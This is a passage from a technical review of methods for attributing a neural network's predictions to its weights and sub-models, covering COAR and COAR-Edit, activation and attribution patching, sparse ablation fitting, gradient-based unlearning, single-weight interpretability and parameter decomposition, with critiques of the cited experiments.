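Some of the remaining error comes from fitting the coefficients to a limited number of runs. With $N$ sub-models and $m$ runs, ordinary least squares adds a prediction error of roughly $N/(m-N)$ times the variance that no linear model could explain. This factor is 0.29 for ResNet-50, and from it and the measured correlation we estimate that unlimited runs would raise the correlation from 0.65 to about 0.73. The same calculation suggests that the error in a typical coefficient is about half the coefficient's size. Individual contributions are therefore much less certain than predictions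 for whole subsets, where many of these errors cancel.

For ResNet-18, this calculation predicts that using a fifth of the runs would lower the correlation by about 0.06. Shah and colleagues tried this and report a drop of 0.05. They also found that COAR still beat leave-one-out on ResNet-50 with 20,000 runs, fewer than the 22,720 that leave-one-out needs. But when there are more unknown coefficients than runs, least squares has no unique solution, and the result depends on how the software picks one.

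COAR also worked on other image networks, with correlations of 0.85 for a network with a single hidden layer, 0.65 for a small vision transformer and about 0.7 for a ResNet-50 for chest X-rays. On deliberately corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the average correlations for ResNet-18 were between 0.6 and 0.8.

Shah and colleagues also applied COAR to two language models, ablating 2.5% of the sub-models in each run. For GPT-2, they scored 64,512 weight vectors on 1,000 short stories, using 200,000 runs per story. The output was the correct-class margin averaged over the story's tokens (words or word pieces), with the actual next token as the correct class. The average correlations were 0.89, 0.85 and 0.83 for test ablations of 1%, 2.5% and 5%. For Phi-2, they grouped the weight vectors in tens, giving 55,552 sub-models, and used 100,000 runs for each of 500 yes-or-no questions about a passage. The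 correlations were lower, at 0.66, 0.66 and 0.58. Averaging over a whole story may make GPT-2's output easier to predict than a single answer. Shah and colleagues don't report the other methods' results on language models, so we can't tell whether COAR's advantage is as large there.

### Using the coefficients to edit a network

If a sub-model has a negative coefficient, ablating it should raise the margin. Shah and colleagues use this in an editing method called COAR-Edit. They choose a set $T$ of target examples whose outputs they want to change and a set $R$ of reference examples that they want to leave alone. For each sub-model, they compare its average coefficients on the two sets:

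$$\tau_i=\frac{\mu_i(T)-\mu_i(R)}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2(T)/|T|+\sigma_i^2(R)/|R|}}.$$

Here $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i^2$ are the mean and variance of $w_i$ over a set. To raise the target margins, COAR-Edit ablates the sub-models with the most negative $\tau_i$, and to lower them, those with the most positive. They tested it on five tasks:

| Task | Sub-models ablated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Correct one ImageNet error | 3 filters in the example shown | ResNet-50's answer changed from "keyboard" to the correct "ballpoint pen" |
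| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 filters | Accuracy on the class fell from 66% to 20%, with overall accuracy preserved |
| Improve accuracy on the worst-served group | 210 filters for birds on unusual backgrounds; 26 for hair colour in portraits | Accuracy on that group rose from 64% to 83% for birds and from 47% to 85% for portraits |
| Remove a backdoor | 25 filters | Accuracy on images with the planted trigger rose from 37% to 84% |
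| Resist misleading text placed on images | 300 weight rows | Accuracy rose from 51% to 89% with synthetic text and from 54% to 86% with real text |

The backdoor was a blue square that Shah and colleagues had added to half of the "airplane" training images, which taught a ResNet-18 to associate the square with airplanes. Adding the square to test images lowered accuracy from 89% to 37%. Removing 25 filters changed accuracy on ordinary images by no more than 1%. The portrait edit lowered overall test accuracy more, by 5%.

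COAR-Edit could correct every misclassified image in the ImageNet validation set, using a separate edit for each. The median edit lowered overall validation accuracy from 75.36% to 75.18%. Levin and colleagues corrected at most 12% of ResNet-50's errors by pruning salient filters, but the comparison favors COAR-Edit because they pruned the same number of filters for every image and their score doesn't show whether zeroing a filter will raise or lower the true class's margin, which COAR-Edit's coefficients estimate.

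Correcting an error by ablating filters doesn't show that those filters were malfunctioning, and the same is true of Levin and colleagues' pruning test. Shah and colleagues report that the edits mostly target late layers, noting that more than 25% of the ablated filters came from the final convolutions of the last three blocks. But those three layers contain 6,144 filters, or 27% of the total, so choosing filters at random would give about the same figure.

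$\tau_i$ is negative when ablating a filter helps the target, but also when the target doesn't need the filter and the reference examples do, so COAR-Edit could choose a filter that is useful for other images. The small losses in accuracy suggest that this isn't a serious problem in most of the tests, though it could be one reason for the 5% loss on portraits.

Hase and colleagues found that locating a fact in a language model didn't help to choose where to edit it. Shah and colleagues take their own results as evidence that localization can help. The two findings are compatible, because COAR-Edit estimates the effect of the same kind of change it then makes. Causal tracing restores activations, while the edits that Hase and colleagues tested rewrite weights. But Shah and colleagues didn't test edits to filters chosen by leave-one-out. For an edit that removes only three filters, leave-one-out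 might do as well, and it would take less than a quarter as many runs on ResNet-50.

### Ablation is not removal

Even a correct prediction of an ablation's effect needs careful interpretation, because the effect depends on what replaces the ablated activation. Suppose a filter outputs 5 on a photograph, and the network's output rises by 3 for every unit of this activation. The filter's average over all photographs is also 5, and it outputs 4 on a similar photograph of another class. Replacing the activation with zero lowers the network's output by 15, replacing it with the average changes nothing, and replacing it with the value from the other photograph lowers the output by 3.

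All three results are correct, but they measure different contributions. Replacing the filter's output with zero measures the effect of everything the filter passes on, including a constant that it would supply for any image. Using the average instead measures only the effect of what is unusual about this image. Using the value from the other photograph measures the effect of what distinguishes the two photographs. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, calls the first two replacements "ablation" and the third "patching".

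Zero can also be far outside a filter's normal range. If the filter's activations are always between 4 and 6, the later layers never received a zero from it during training, and their response to one may have little to do with the filter's usual role. In a remark headed "Ablation is not removal", Shah and colleagues acknowledge that ablation systematically pushes activations outside their usual distribution, and say that COAR aims to predict the resulting change in output.

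Batch normalisation complicates this further, because a filter with zeroed weights can still pass on a constant, which may also be outside the filter's normal range.

Shah and colleagues tried a milder ablation on ResNet-18 that halves the activations instead of zeroing them. The average correlation was above 0.75 for most fractions between 1% and 40%, and the resulting coefficients also predicted the effects of full ablation. This suggests that COAR doesn't depend on extreme disruption. But halving also moves an activation towards zero, so we'd expect similar coefficients. Replacing activations with their averages would be a better test of whether the choice of replacement matters.

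A large drop after ablation may show only that the network was disrupted. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) makes this point about attention heads, and notes that removing them doesn't by itself show a controlled change towards the opposite answer. To show that, we'd have to replace the heads' outputs with those from an input that calls for the opposite answer and check whether the model gives that answer. Even if it did, this wouldn't prove that the chosen heads are sufficient by themselves, because the rest of the model is still running.

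In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026) found small sets of attention heads that language models need for particular skills, such as arithmetic. When they kept those heads and ablated most of the others, the models performed poorly. An ablation can therefore show that a sub-model is needed, given a particular replacement for the sub-model and an otherwise intact network, without showing that it is sufficient on its own.

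### Patching activations instead of weights

Much of the work on language models changes activations rather than parameters. In activation patching, researchers run the model on a "clean" prompt and a similar "corrupted" one that should produce a different answer. They then repeat the clean run once for each sub-model, copying in that sub-model's activation from the corrupted run and measuring how much the output changes.

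Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together. If a sub-model's activation is $h$ on the clean prompt and $h'$ on the corrupted one, the estimated change in output is

$$(h'-h)\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial h}.$$

The estimate requires two forward passes for the activations and one backward pass for the derivatives. Because it is first-order, it is unreliable when the output curves between $h$ and $h'$.

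*Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation* compares leave-one-out to activation patching and gradient-times-parameter to attribution patching. In a simple case we can show the second connection exactly. Suppose a weight $\theta$ produces the activation $h_t=\theta x_t$ at each word position $t$. If we use zero as the replacement at every position, attribution patching gives

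$$-\sum_t h_t\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_t} = -\theta\sum_t x_t\frac{\partial f}{\partial h_t} = -\theta\,\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta},$$

which is the gradient-times-parameter score with a minus sign.

Patching and parameter ablation differ when the replacement value isn't zero or covers only some positions. A patch can change an attention head's output at one word using information from a second prompt, while a parameter ablation affects every word of every prompt. Patching is therefore better for finding where a model uses a particular piece of information, and parameter ablation is better for showing the effect of permanently editing the weights.

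*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes two newer versions of attribution patching that are meant to improve the gradient. EAP-IG averages the derivative over several points on a straight line between the corrupted and clean inputs, much as integrated gradients does. RelP replaces the derivative with a relevance signal that follows rules designed to conserve the total credit from one layer to the next. RelP needs only one backward pass.

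Researchers often test such methods by ablating or restoring the top-ranked sub-models, which can be a fairly easy test. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) includes attribution patching in a comparison of this kind on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The score is the model's confidence after restoration minus its confidence after ablation. On one set of prompts, ranking attention heads by the size of their activations scored 92.8, while a random ranking scored 7.8. When such a crude method scores so high, there is little room to show that a better one is more accurate. COAR's test is harder because it requires predictions about arbitrary subsets of sub-models.

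### Reducing the number of runs

COAR's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. At 100,000 runs per image, computing attributions for all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set would take 5 billion forward passes through ResNet-50. Gradient-times-parameter would need 50,000 forward and backward passes.

One way to save runs is to assume that only a few sub-models matter. Bair and colleagues ablate random sets of attention heads and fit a linear model, as COAR does, but they use a method called the Lasso, which adds a penalty on the size of the coefficients:

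$$\min_{\beta_0,\,x}\;\frac{1}{2M}\|y-(\beta_0+\Phi x)\|_2^2+\lambda\|x\|_1.$$

Here $y$ lists the model's accuracy in each of $M$ evaluations, $\Phi$ records which heads were ablated, $\beta_0$ is the baseline accuracy and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty, which pushes most of the coefficients in $x$ to exactly zero. If only $k$ of $N$ heads matter and their effects roughly add up, compressed sensing theory implies that about $k\log(N/k)$ evaluations are enough, up to a constant factor. For 5 important heads out of 1,024, this expression is about 27.

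Bair and colleagues report accuracy comparable to searching head by head, with up to 50 times fewer evaluations. They also balance the random sets so that each head is ablated about equally often, which makes the estimates more stable. Ablating as few as five heads lowered performance on the chosen skill by up to 60% and had little effect on unrelated tasks. They tested Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

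Much of the saving comes from using a different output, the model's accuracy on a set of questions such as 100 mathematics problems. The coefficients therefore show which heads a skill depends on, not why the model gave one particular answer. There are also far fewer heads than filters or weight rows. The assumption that only a few components matter would fail for a single prediction that depends slightly on thousands of filters.

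*Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) also fits a separate linear model for each example, but it ablates attention heads, which reduces the number of runs to 10,000. Each run ablates 75% of the heads, so $p=0.75$ in the earlier formula. Each head in a redundant pair would get a coefficient of 0.75, and the two coefficients would add up to 1.5 times the effect of removing both heads. Heavy ablation makes redundant heads easier to detect, but the coefficients measure each head's effect in a network with most of its heads missing.

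Another approach drops the linear formula. For the redundant pair, adding one interaction term gives a perfect fit. With $x_a$ and $x_b$ equal to 1 for intact parts and 0 for ablated ones, the output is

$$x_a+x_b-x_ax_b.$$

Finding the right interactions among all the possible ones is difficult. In *ProxySPEX*, Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) observed that when a large group of features interacts strongly, smaller groups within it usually do too. They fit gradient-boosted trees, which add up the predictions of many small decision trees and can find such nested interactions without trying every combination. They then extract the strongest interactions from the trees. ProxySPEX predicts as accurately as its predecessor, SPEX, with about a tenth as many model runs.

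Most of the experiments mask words or image patches instead of sub-models. In those tests, ProxySPEX predicted the output about 15% to 25% better than the Lasso, whose accuracy stopped improving as the number of runs grew. Butler and colleagues also applied ProxySPEX to the attention heads of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where it let them prune more heads than the Lasso did. Interactions between heads in the same layer mattered more in deeper layers.

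Applying this to individual filters would take a lot of compute. The smallest number of runs in their main comparison was $2n\log_2 n$ for $n$ features. For ResNet-50's 22,720 filters, this would be about 660,000 runs per image, over six times as many as COAR uses.

*Matryoshka attribution* learns a ranking with gradient descent instead of fitting a formula to random ablations. At each training step, it picks a random number $k$ and gives the sub-models soft masks between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, with higher values for those that currently rank higher. It uses each mask to mix the sub-model's activation with one from another input, then updates the ranking to preserve the original behaviour. Because $k$ changes at every step, one ranking works for sets of any size. Older mask-learning methods need a separate mask for each size, and in the paper's comparison they used about 50 times as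 much compute.

On the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which measures how well the selected parts preserve a language model's behaviour, the method scored 5.6 and the runner-up 1.95. But its ranking is fitted to a task using many examples, and it only identifies which parts to keep. Unlike a component attribution, it can't be used to predict the output after an arbitrary ablation.

The remaining option is to fit one function for many examples instead of fitting each example separately. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) trains such a function on many ablations of many examples, and the function can then estimate the coefficients for a new example with little computation. It uses the model's attention to score parts of the input text. A similar function for filters or heads would have to predict how a sub-model's contribution varies from input to input, and its estimates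 would need checking against actual ablations on inputs it wasn't trained on.

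## Weight saliency in large language models

The formulas for scoring weights in image classifiers also apply to language models. But a language model produces a series of tokens instead of one label, so we have to decide which output to explain. It also contains more kinds of sub-model. Because the model is so large, storing a separate gradient for every prompt takes a lot of space.

### Which weights to group

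*Locate, Steer, and Improve* describes each transformer layer as two blocks, one of attention heads and one of neurons. Both blocks read from the residual stream, a shared vector for each token, and add their results back to it. A head has four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine which tokens it reads from, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies from them. We can therefore score a whole head or either pair of matrices. A neuron consists of one vector of incoming weights and one of outgoing weights.

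Levin and colleagues scored matrix columns in BERT. A column may hold all the weights that feed one neuron or all the weights that multiply one entry of the residual stream, depending on how the software stores the matrix.

Scores for single weights inside an attention head are partly arbitrary. Suppose a head has two internal dimensions, with value weights (2, 0) and output weights (3, 0). For an input of 1, it outputs 2 × 3 + 0 × 0 = 6. Rotating both pairs by 45 degrees gives value weights $(\sqrt2, \sqrt2)$ and output weights $(3/\sqrt2, 3/\sqrt2)$, and the head still outputs 3 + 3 = 6. But the gradient-times-parameter scores of the two value weights change from 6 and 0 to 3 and 3, with only their sum staying the same. Neurons can't be mixed this way because each one applies its activation function separately.

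An expert has a gradient of exactly zero on any input for which the router doesn't select it. An expert that handles a rare topic would therefore get a very high standardised score whenever it ran, like the filter that responds to one image in a hundred. The score would mostly show that the router had selected the expert, which we can find out directly from the router.

### Which output to differentiate

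Suppose a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". We could differentiate the loss for the correct token, "Canberra", as Levin and colleagues did with image labels. That gradient involves every token in the vocabulary and tends to grow with the length of the error vector, so a confident mistake produces high saliency scores throughout the network.

A contrast between the two answers avoids this. The softmax divides both probabilities by the same total, which cancels when we subtract their logarithms:

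$$\log p_{\text{Sydney}}-\log p_{\text{Canberra}} = z_{\text{Sydney}}-z_{\text{Canberra}}.$$

The derivative with respect to a weight is then the difference between the derivatives of the two logits, with no factor for the model's confidence. A weight that raises both logits equally scores zero, even though it may help the model answer with a city. The contrast therefore explains why the model chose Sydney over Canberra, but not why it named a city.

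For a longer answer, we usually add up or average the losses of its tokens. The gradients add up too, so a weight's opposite effects on different tokens can cancel. Tokens to which the model gave a low probability also tend to dominate the sum, since tokens it predicted confidently have short error vectors. The softmax totals cancel when we contrast two tokens, but with two long answers they stop cancelling once the answers diverge, because the model is then predicting from different text.

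### The memory cost of separate gradients

One gradient for a model with 3 billion parameters takes 6 gigabytes at two bytes per number, and a thousand gradients would take 6 terabytes. Standardising the scores of neurons or heads doesn't require storing every gradient. After each prompt, we can average the gradient within each neuron or head, update its running mean and standard deviation, and discard the gradient. Standardising every weight separately would require two more arrays as large as the model.

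For some scores, we don't even have to form the gradient. Let a weight matrix $W$ turn the activations $z_t$ at token $t$ into the sums $a_t = Wz_t$, and let $\delta_t$ be the derivatives of the loss with respect to those sums. The gradient for $W$ is $\sum_t\delta_tz_t^T$, so the sum of the gradient-times-parameter scores over the whole matrix is

$$\sum_t \delta_t\cdot a_t,$$

which uses only numbers that the backward pass already computes. The squared norm of the gradient is

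$$\sum_{s,t}(\delta_s\cdot\delta_t)(z_s\cdot z_t).$$

For 500 tokens, this needs two tables of 250,000 entries each, while the gradient of a 3,000 × 8,000 matrix has 24 million entries. The mean absolute gradient has no such shortcut, because we have to add up all the tokens' effects on a weight before taking the absolute value.

### Breaking a model by deleting 1,500 weights

Datta and colleagues used their version of the gradient-times-parameter score to find weights that LLaMA3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-12B can't work without. For each task, they scored the weights in the attention and feed-forward matrices using gradients from a set of examples, then set the weights with the most extreme scores to zero. The tasks were writing code, solving school mathematics problems and choosing sensible continuations of a text.

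Removing about 1,500 weights, or 0.5 per million, reduced LLaMA3.2-3B's accuracy nearly to zero on most of these tasks. Removing as many weights chosen by gradient alone or size alone did much less damage. With 8,000 weights removed, Qwen3-4B responded to a problem about a boy called Greg by repeating his name. It still solved the problem after losing 8,000 weights chosen by gradient alone or size alone.

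The difference makes sense because a weight with a large gradient may be so close to zero that deleting it hardly matters, and a large weight may feed a part of the network that the task doesn't use. Multiplying a weight by its gradient gives a low score in both cases.

However, the results contradict the score's implication that deleting the weights with the most negative scores should lower the loss. Datta and colleagues found that deleting weights from either end of the ranking caused collapse. They measured accuracy instead of loss, but the loss is very unlikely to have fallen on a task the model could no longer do.

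The first-order estimate failed in the same way for the two-neuron network with a target of 4. The second-order term, $\frac12h_{ii}\theta_i^2$, grows with the square of the weight, so it can outweigh the first-order term when the weight and $h_{ii}$ are both large. Both ends of the ranking are likely to contain such weights. Deleting many weights together also adds interactions that the individual scores leave out. The size of a score can therefore help find critical weights even when its sign doesn't match the effect of deleting them.

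Datta and colleagues also found that the average score was close to zero in every layer. By the gate derivation, a layer's scores add up to minus the slope of the loss as we scale the whole layer. The average may be close to zero because training would already have changed the layer's scale if that lowered the loss.

Which layer is most important again depends on how we combine the scores. Most of the deleted weights were in the last layers, but the average absolute score was highest in the early and middle layers. Even the most affected layer of Gemma3-12B lost at most 6,665 of its 224 million weights, or about 0.003%.

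These experiments find weights that a model needs, but those weights don't necessarily explain a particular answer. If deleting a weight ruins right and wrong answers alike, its importance doesn't explain why the model said "Sydney" instead of "Canberra". To explain that choice, we'd look for weights whose scores on this prompt differ from their usual scores, then check whether changing them affects this choice more than others. Datta and colleagues instead combined gradients over a task, which is better suited to finding weights that matter for many answers.

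### Allocating experts and storage

Their scores may be more useful for deciding how to divide limited resources among a model's layers. In one test, Datta and colleagues distributed a fixed number of experts, 140 for LLaMA3.2-3B and 240 for Gemma3-12B. They ranked all the weights in the model and gave more experts to layers whose weights had a higher average rank. They compared this method with three fixed patterns and AlphaLoRA, which allocates experts using the statistical properties of each layer's weight matrices. The table shows average accuracy on three language and science tasks.

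| How they allocated the experts | LLaMA3.2-3B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaLoRA | 59.61% | 81.53% |
| Best fixed pattern | 60.77% | 83.33% |
| Ranking by lowest scores | 61.87% | 82.64% |
| Ranking by highest scores | 61.78% | 83.37% |
| Ranking by largest absolute scores | 60.27% | 84.40% |

Datta and colleagues' allocation consistently beats the alternatives with only one of their three rankings, although they claim a consistent advantage. The ranking that did best on each model did worse than a fixed pattern on the other model. The gains are also small compared with the uncertainty. With three runs per test, the standard error of the best LLaMA3.2-3B result was about 2 percentage points.

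In another test, they compressed the models by storing the highest-scoring 5% or 10% of weight groups in 16 bits and the rest in 4 bits. LLaMA3.2-3B then solved 35.2% of programming problems on average, compared with 29.2% when they chose the 16-bit groups at random and 34.8% when they chose them by Optimal Brain Surgeon scores. For Gemma3-12B, all three figures were between 52% and 54%. Rounding a weight usually changes it less than deleting it does, so a first-order score should be more reliable for rounding, but Optimal Brain Surgeon, an older second-order score, did almost as well.

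### Finding memorised text and removing it

Unlearning methods try to make a model behave as though it had never seen certain training data. In 2023, this was already a use for weight gradients. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SalUn*, calculated the gradient of the loss on the data to forget, then allowed only the weights with large gradients to change:

$$m_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } |\partial\ell_f/\partial\theta_i|\ge\gamma,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

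Here $\ell_f$ is the loss on that data and $\gamma$ is a threshold, usually the median, so half the weights can change. They then trained these weights so that the model gives random wrong labels to the data to forget and correct labels to the rest.

They compared the result with a network retrained from scratch without the data, using four measures of accuracy and privacy. When they removed a random 10% of CIFAR-10's training images from a ResNet-18, the average difference across these measures was 1.15 percentage points, compared with 2.26 for the next-best existing method. When they removed half the images, the differences were 2.65 and 3.72. When they tried random masks in an image generator, some pictures came out as noise, and the quality of classes they wanted to keep got worse. The comparison supports choosing weights by gradient, but a mask that includes half the network gives little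 information about where the network stores anything.

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) used a much smaller mask. They studied GPT-Neo 125M, whose training data is public, and found 442 paragraphs it had memorised. Given the first 50 tokens of one of these, the model reproduced the next 50 exactly. They calculated the gradient of the loss on those last 50 tokens and scored each weight matrix by its largest absolute derivative.

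The gradients on memorised paragraphs were smaller overall than on other text, as we'd expect when a model predicts every token confidently, but they were more concentrated in the lower layers. The value matrix of one head in layer 1 ranked first, even though it is small and a larger matrix has more chances to contain an extreme derivative. This head gives most of its attention to rare tokens, with a correlation of −0.97 between its attention and how common a token is. Stoehr and colleagues suggest that the model may recognise a paragraph by its rare words.

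They then updated only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients, for ten steps. The objective raised the loss on a memorised paragraph and penalised changes to the model's predictions on other text. Updating only these weights removed more of the memorised text than updating every weight, and changed other continuations less. Updating a random 0.1% of weights didn't work.

However, the penalty can't have helped them choose the weights. It measures the difference from the original model's predictions, so at the original weights it is at its minimum of zero, and its gradient is zero too. The initial gradient therefore comes entirely from the memorised text, and weights that also matter for other text would be just as likely to be selected. A mask that excluded those weights might do less damage, and Stoehr and colleagues did find it hard to remove memorised paragraphs while leaving everything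 else unchanged.

Datta and colleagues returned to unlearning in 2026 with larger models, selecting whole layers instead of single weights. They restricted an existing unlearning method to the 75% of layers ranked highest by their score, and tested it on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model has to forget facts about fictitious authors. One of their measures compares the probabilities of true and false answers, and is higher when the model no longer favours the true ones. With absolute scores, this measure rose from 0.497 to 0.589 for LLaMA3.2-3B and from 0.289 to 0.360 for Gemma3-12B. General ability fell slightly for LLaMA, from 0.565 to 0.562, and rose for Gemma, from 0.532 to 0.589.

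Unlearning was also 1.2 times faster on LLaMA3.2-3B and 2.6 times faster on Gemma3-12B. But Datta and colleagues don't report freezing a random quarter of the layers for comparison. Freezing random layers would also save time and might protect the model's general ability, so we can't tell how much the ranking contributed.

### Whether localisation helps with editing

All these methods assume that finding the right weights helps us change a model. Hase and colleagues cast doubt on this by finding that causal tracing hardly predicted where edits would work, although they didn't test weight gradients.

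That result should be interpreted cautiously because ROME, the editing method in their main test, averaged 99% success at layer 6 and above 96% at every other tested layer except the last. Most of the variation in success probably came from the last layer, which left little variation for tracing to predict across the others.

Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained an average of 58.5% of the variation, leaving much more unexplained. Tracing still explained at most another 3.2%. It explained the most when the task was to restore the correct answer to a prompt with a corrupted subject, which is close to what tracing itself does. Their conclusion therefore doesn't depend on ROME succeeding almost everywhere.

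Hase and colleagues suggest that a transformer builds up information over many layers, so an edit in one layer can override what others supply. In their view, tracing shows where a model carries a fact, while editing shows where we can intervene to change it. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) takes its title from the converse question of whether a successful edit is evidence about where the fact is located. If Hase and colleagues are right that tracing and editing answer different questions, a successful edit provides no such evidence.

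Stoehr and colleagues present their sparse updates as a case where localisation does inform editing. But they chose the weights by the gradient of the objective they then optimised, which gives these weights the same built-in advantage as the salient filters in Levin and colleagues' correction test. The unlearning test therefore shows that changing these weights is an efficient way to unlearn the paragraph, not that the weights store it. Stoehr and colleagues also tried activation patching, which identified other parts of the model. They could address Hase and colleagues' question by updating the highest-gradient weights in one layer at a time and checking whether unlearning works best in the layers where the gradients are largest.

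Datta and colleagues used their score, calculated from the loss on the new fact, to choose which layer to edit when changing a fact. This raised the overall editing score by an average of 3.38% compared with choosing the layer by causal mediation analysis, a method related to tracing. Most of the gain came from Gemma3-12B, where the editing score on one dataset rose from 0.751 to 0.810. For LLaMA3.2-3B, the differences were tiny, and on one dataset the editing score fell from 0.814 to 0.803.

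This doesn't contradict Hase and colleagues, who also found that the choice of layer matters. A gradient for the new fact measures how the model responds to an edit, not where it stored the old fact. Datta and colleagues used a tenth of the examples to choose one layer for each model and dataset. They could have tried editing every layer on those same examples, and it would be useful to know whether the gradient works better than this trial and error.

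### Single weights in sparse transformers

Knowing that a weight matters is more informative if we can describe when it matters. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tried to describe this automatically. They mainly studied two small transformers, one trained on Python code and the other on simple stories. Training had forced about 98% or 99% of the weights in these models to zero.

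The researchers set one nonzero weight at a time to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. Another language model read those passages and wrote up to 100 short rules, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To test a rule, the researchers restored the weight only where the rule applied, then only where it didn't. A rule passed if the first restoration undid at least 75% of the effect of deleting the weight, the second undid at most 25%, and the rule applied to no more than half of the text. For the `import` rule, the two figures were 100% and 0%.

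Datta and colleagues looked for almost the opposite. A weight that the model needs at every token would fail their test, because no rule covering half the text or less could account for most of its effect.

According to the abstract, 12 to 31% of weights in the sparse models have a single short description that works. The detailed results depend on how strict the test is. The table shows the share of nonzero weights that passed.

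| Model | Text used to write the rule | One sample of new text | Reliable over ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, code | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The sparse models do better on every test, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim found the same ranking whichever of four language models wrote the rules. The absolute rates are less certain, because they differed by up to 30 percentage points between the four. The score also depends on the kind of rule. For example, one weight helps prevent the code model from closing a quotation too early. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best rule based on the current token alone scored −0.98 for this weight, while a rule that could look back up to eight tokens scored 0.83.

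Examining single weights can also reveal distinctions that aren't visible in a neuron's activation. One neuron in the code model appeared to just detect numbers, but its nine nonzero incoming weights had separate rules, including rules for single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. The rules describe when each weight matters, but not what it computes. For example, we could know that a weight matters at `import` without knowing whether it helps predict the next token by adding information about the module's name or by suppressing an alternative.

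Dense models may still have understandable parts despite their low rates. Deleting one of their weights usually has a very small effect, which makes any rule hard to test, and a single function may be spread over many weights. In the rotated attention head, for example, both value weights scored 3 even though the head still had only one active direction.

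## Finding the sub-models instead of assuming them

The methods so far all score sub-models chosen in advance, usually parts of the architecture. These may not match the functions the network computes. In the rotated attention head, for example, scoring the two value weights separately split a single function in two. Filters and whole heads can have the same problem, because one computation may run across several heads and one head may take part in several unrelated computations. Parameter decomposition methods therefore learn the sub-models from the network itself.

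### Sub-models as vectors in parameter space

A network's parameters, listed in a fixed order, form a vector $\theta$. A filter corresponds to a vector of the same length, with the filter's weights in their usual positions and zeros everywhere else. The vectors for all the parts of the network add up to $\theta$. But we can also divide $\theta$ in ways that split a weight among several parts.

Suppose a layer multiplies a pair of inputs by a matrix that we split in two:

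$$\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}+\begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix on the left looks like two separate connections, each with a weight of 2. But suppose the inputs are always (1, 1) or (1, −1). On (1, 1), the $\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix}$ part outputs (2, 2) and the other part outputs (0, 0), so we could delete the other part without changing the output. On (1, −1), we could delete the first part instead. Each input needs only one of these two parts, but both of the original connections. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1) instead, the original connections would be the better division. The best choice of sub-models depends on the inputs as well as the weights.

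*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues, 2025) introduced Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition (APD), a method for finding such parts. APD learns vectors $P_1,\dots,P_C$, called parameter components. The components should add up to the network's parameters, as few as possible should be needed for any one input, and each should be as simple as possible. Braun and colleagues call components that meet these conditions the network's mechanisms. They point out that a neuron-by-neuron description of a network is also perfectly accurate, but is longer than necessary if the network's real steps are spread across many neurons.

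### How APD trains the components

APD starts by estimating how much each component matters on an input $x$. If the network has $d$ outputs $f_1,\dots,f_d$, the attribution of component $c$ is

$$A_c(x)=\sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{o=1}^{d}\left(\sum_i\frac{\partial f_o}{\partial\theta_i}\,P_{c,i}\right)^2}.$$

The inner sum estimates, to first order, how much output $o$ would fall if we subtracted the component from the parameters. The rest of the formula combines these estimates into one typical size.

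Now suppose that the component consists of one filter's own weights, so $P_{c,i}=\theta_i$ inside the filter and 0 elsewhere. The inner sum becomes

$$\sum_{i\in\text{filter}}\theta_i\,\frac{\partial f_o}{\partial\theta_i},$$

which is the filter's gradient-times-parameter score. With a single output, the square and the square root cancel except for the sign, and the attribution is the absolute value of that score. APD therefore extends a familiar score to sub-models that don't follow the boundaries between filters.

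In the matrix example, the two parts have attributions of 2 and 0 on the input (1, 1). The two original connections would each get about 1.4 on both this input and (1, −1), so their scores wouldn't show that the layer treats the two inputs differently.

APD then keeps the $k$ components with the highest attributions, adds them together and runs the network with only those parameters. In practice, it fixes the total for a whole batch of inputs, so $k$ is an average and needn't be a whole number. Let $s_c(x)$ be 1 for the selected components and 0 for the others. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

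$$\mathcal L_{\text{faithfulness}}=\sum_i\Big(\theta_i-\sum_c P_{c,i}\Big)^2,$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{minimality}}=D\Big(f(x;\theta),\;f\big(x;\textstyle\sum_c s_c(x)P_c\big)\Big),$$

$$\mathcal L_{\text{simplicity}}=\sum_c s_c(x)\sum_{l,m}|\lambda_{c,l,m}|^p.$$

The faithfulness loss makes the components add up to the original parameters. The minimality loss uses a distance $D$ between outputs to make the selected components reproduce the original output by themselves. The simplicity loss favours components whose matrices have low rank, where rank is the number of independent directions in a matrix's output. Both matrices on the right of the example have rank one. The singular values $\lambda_{c,l,m}$ measure how strongly component $c$ acts along each of its directions in layer $l$. Penalising them with a power $p$ below 1 pushes many to zero. Without the simplicity loss, the whole network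 could count as one component.

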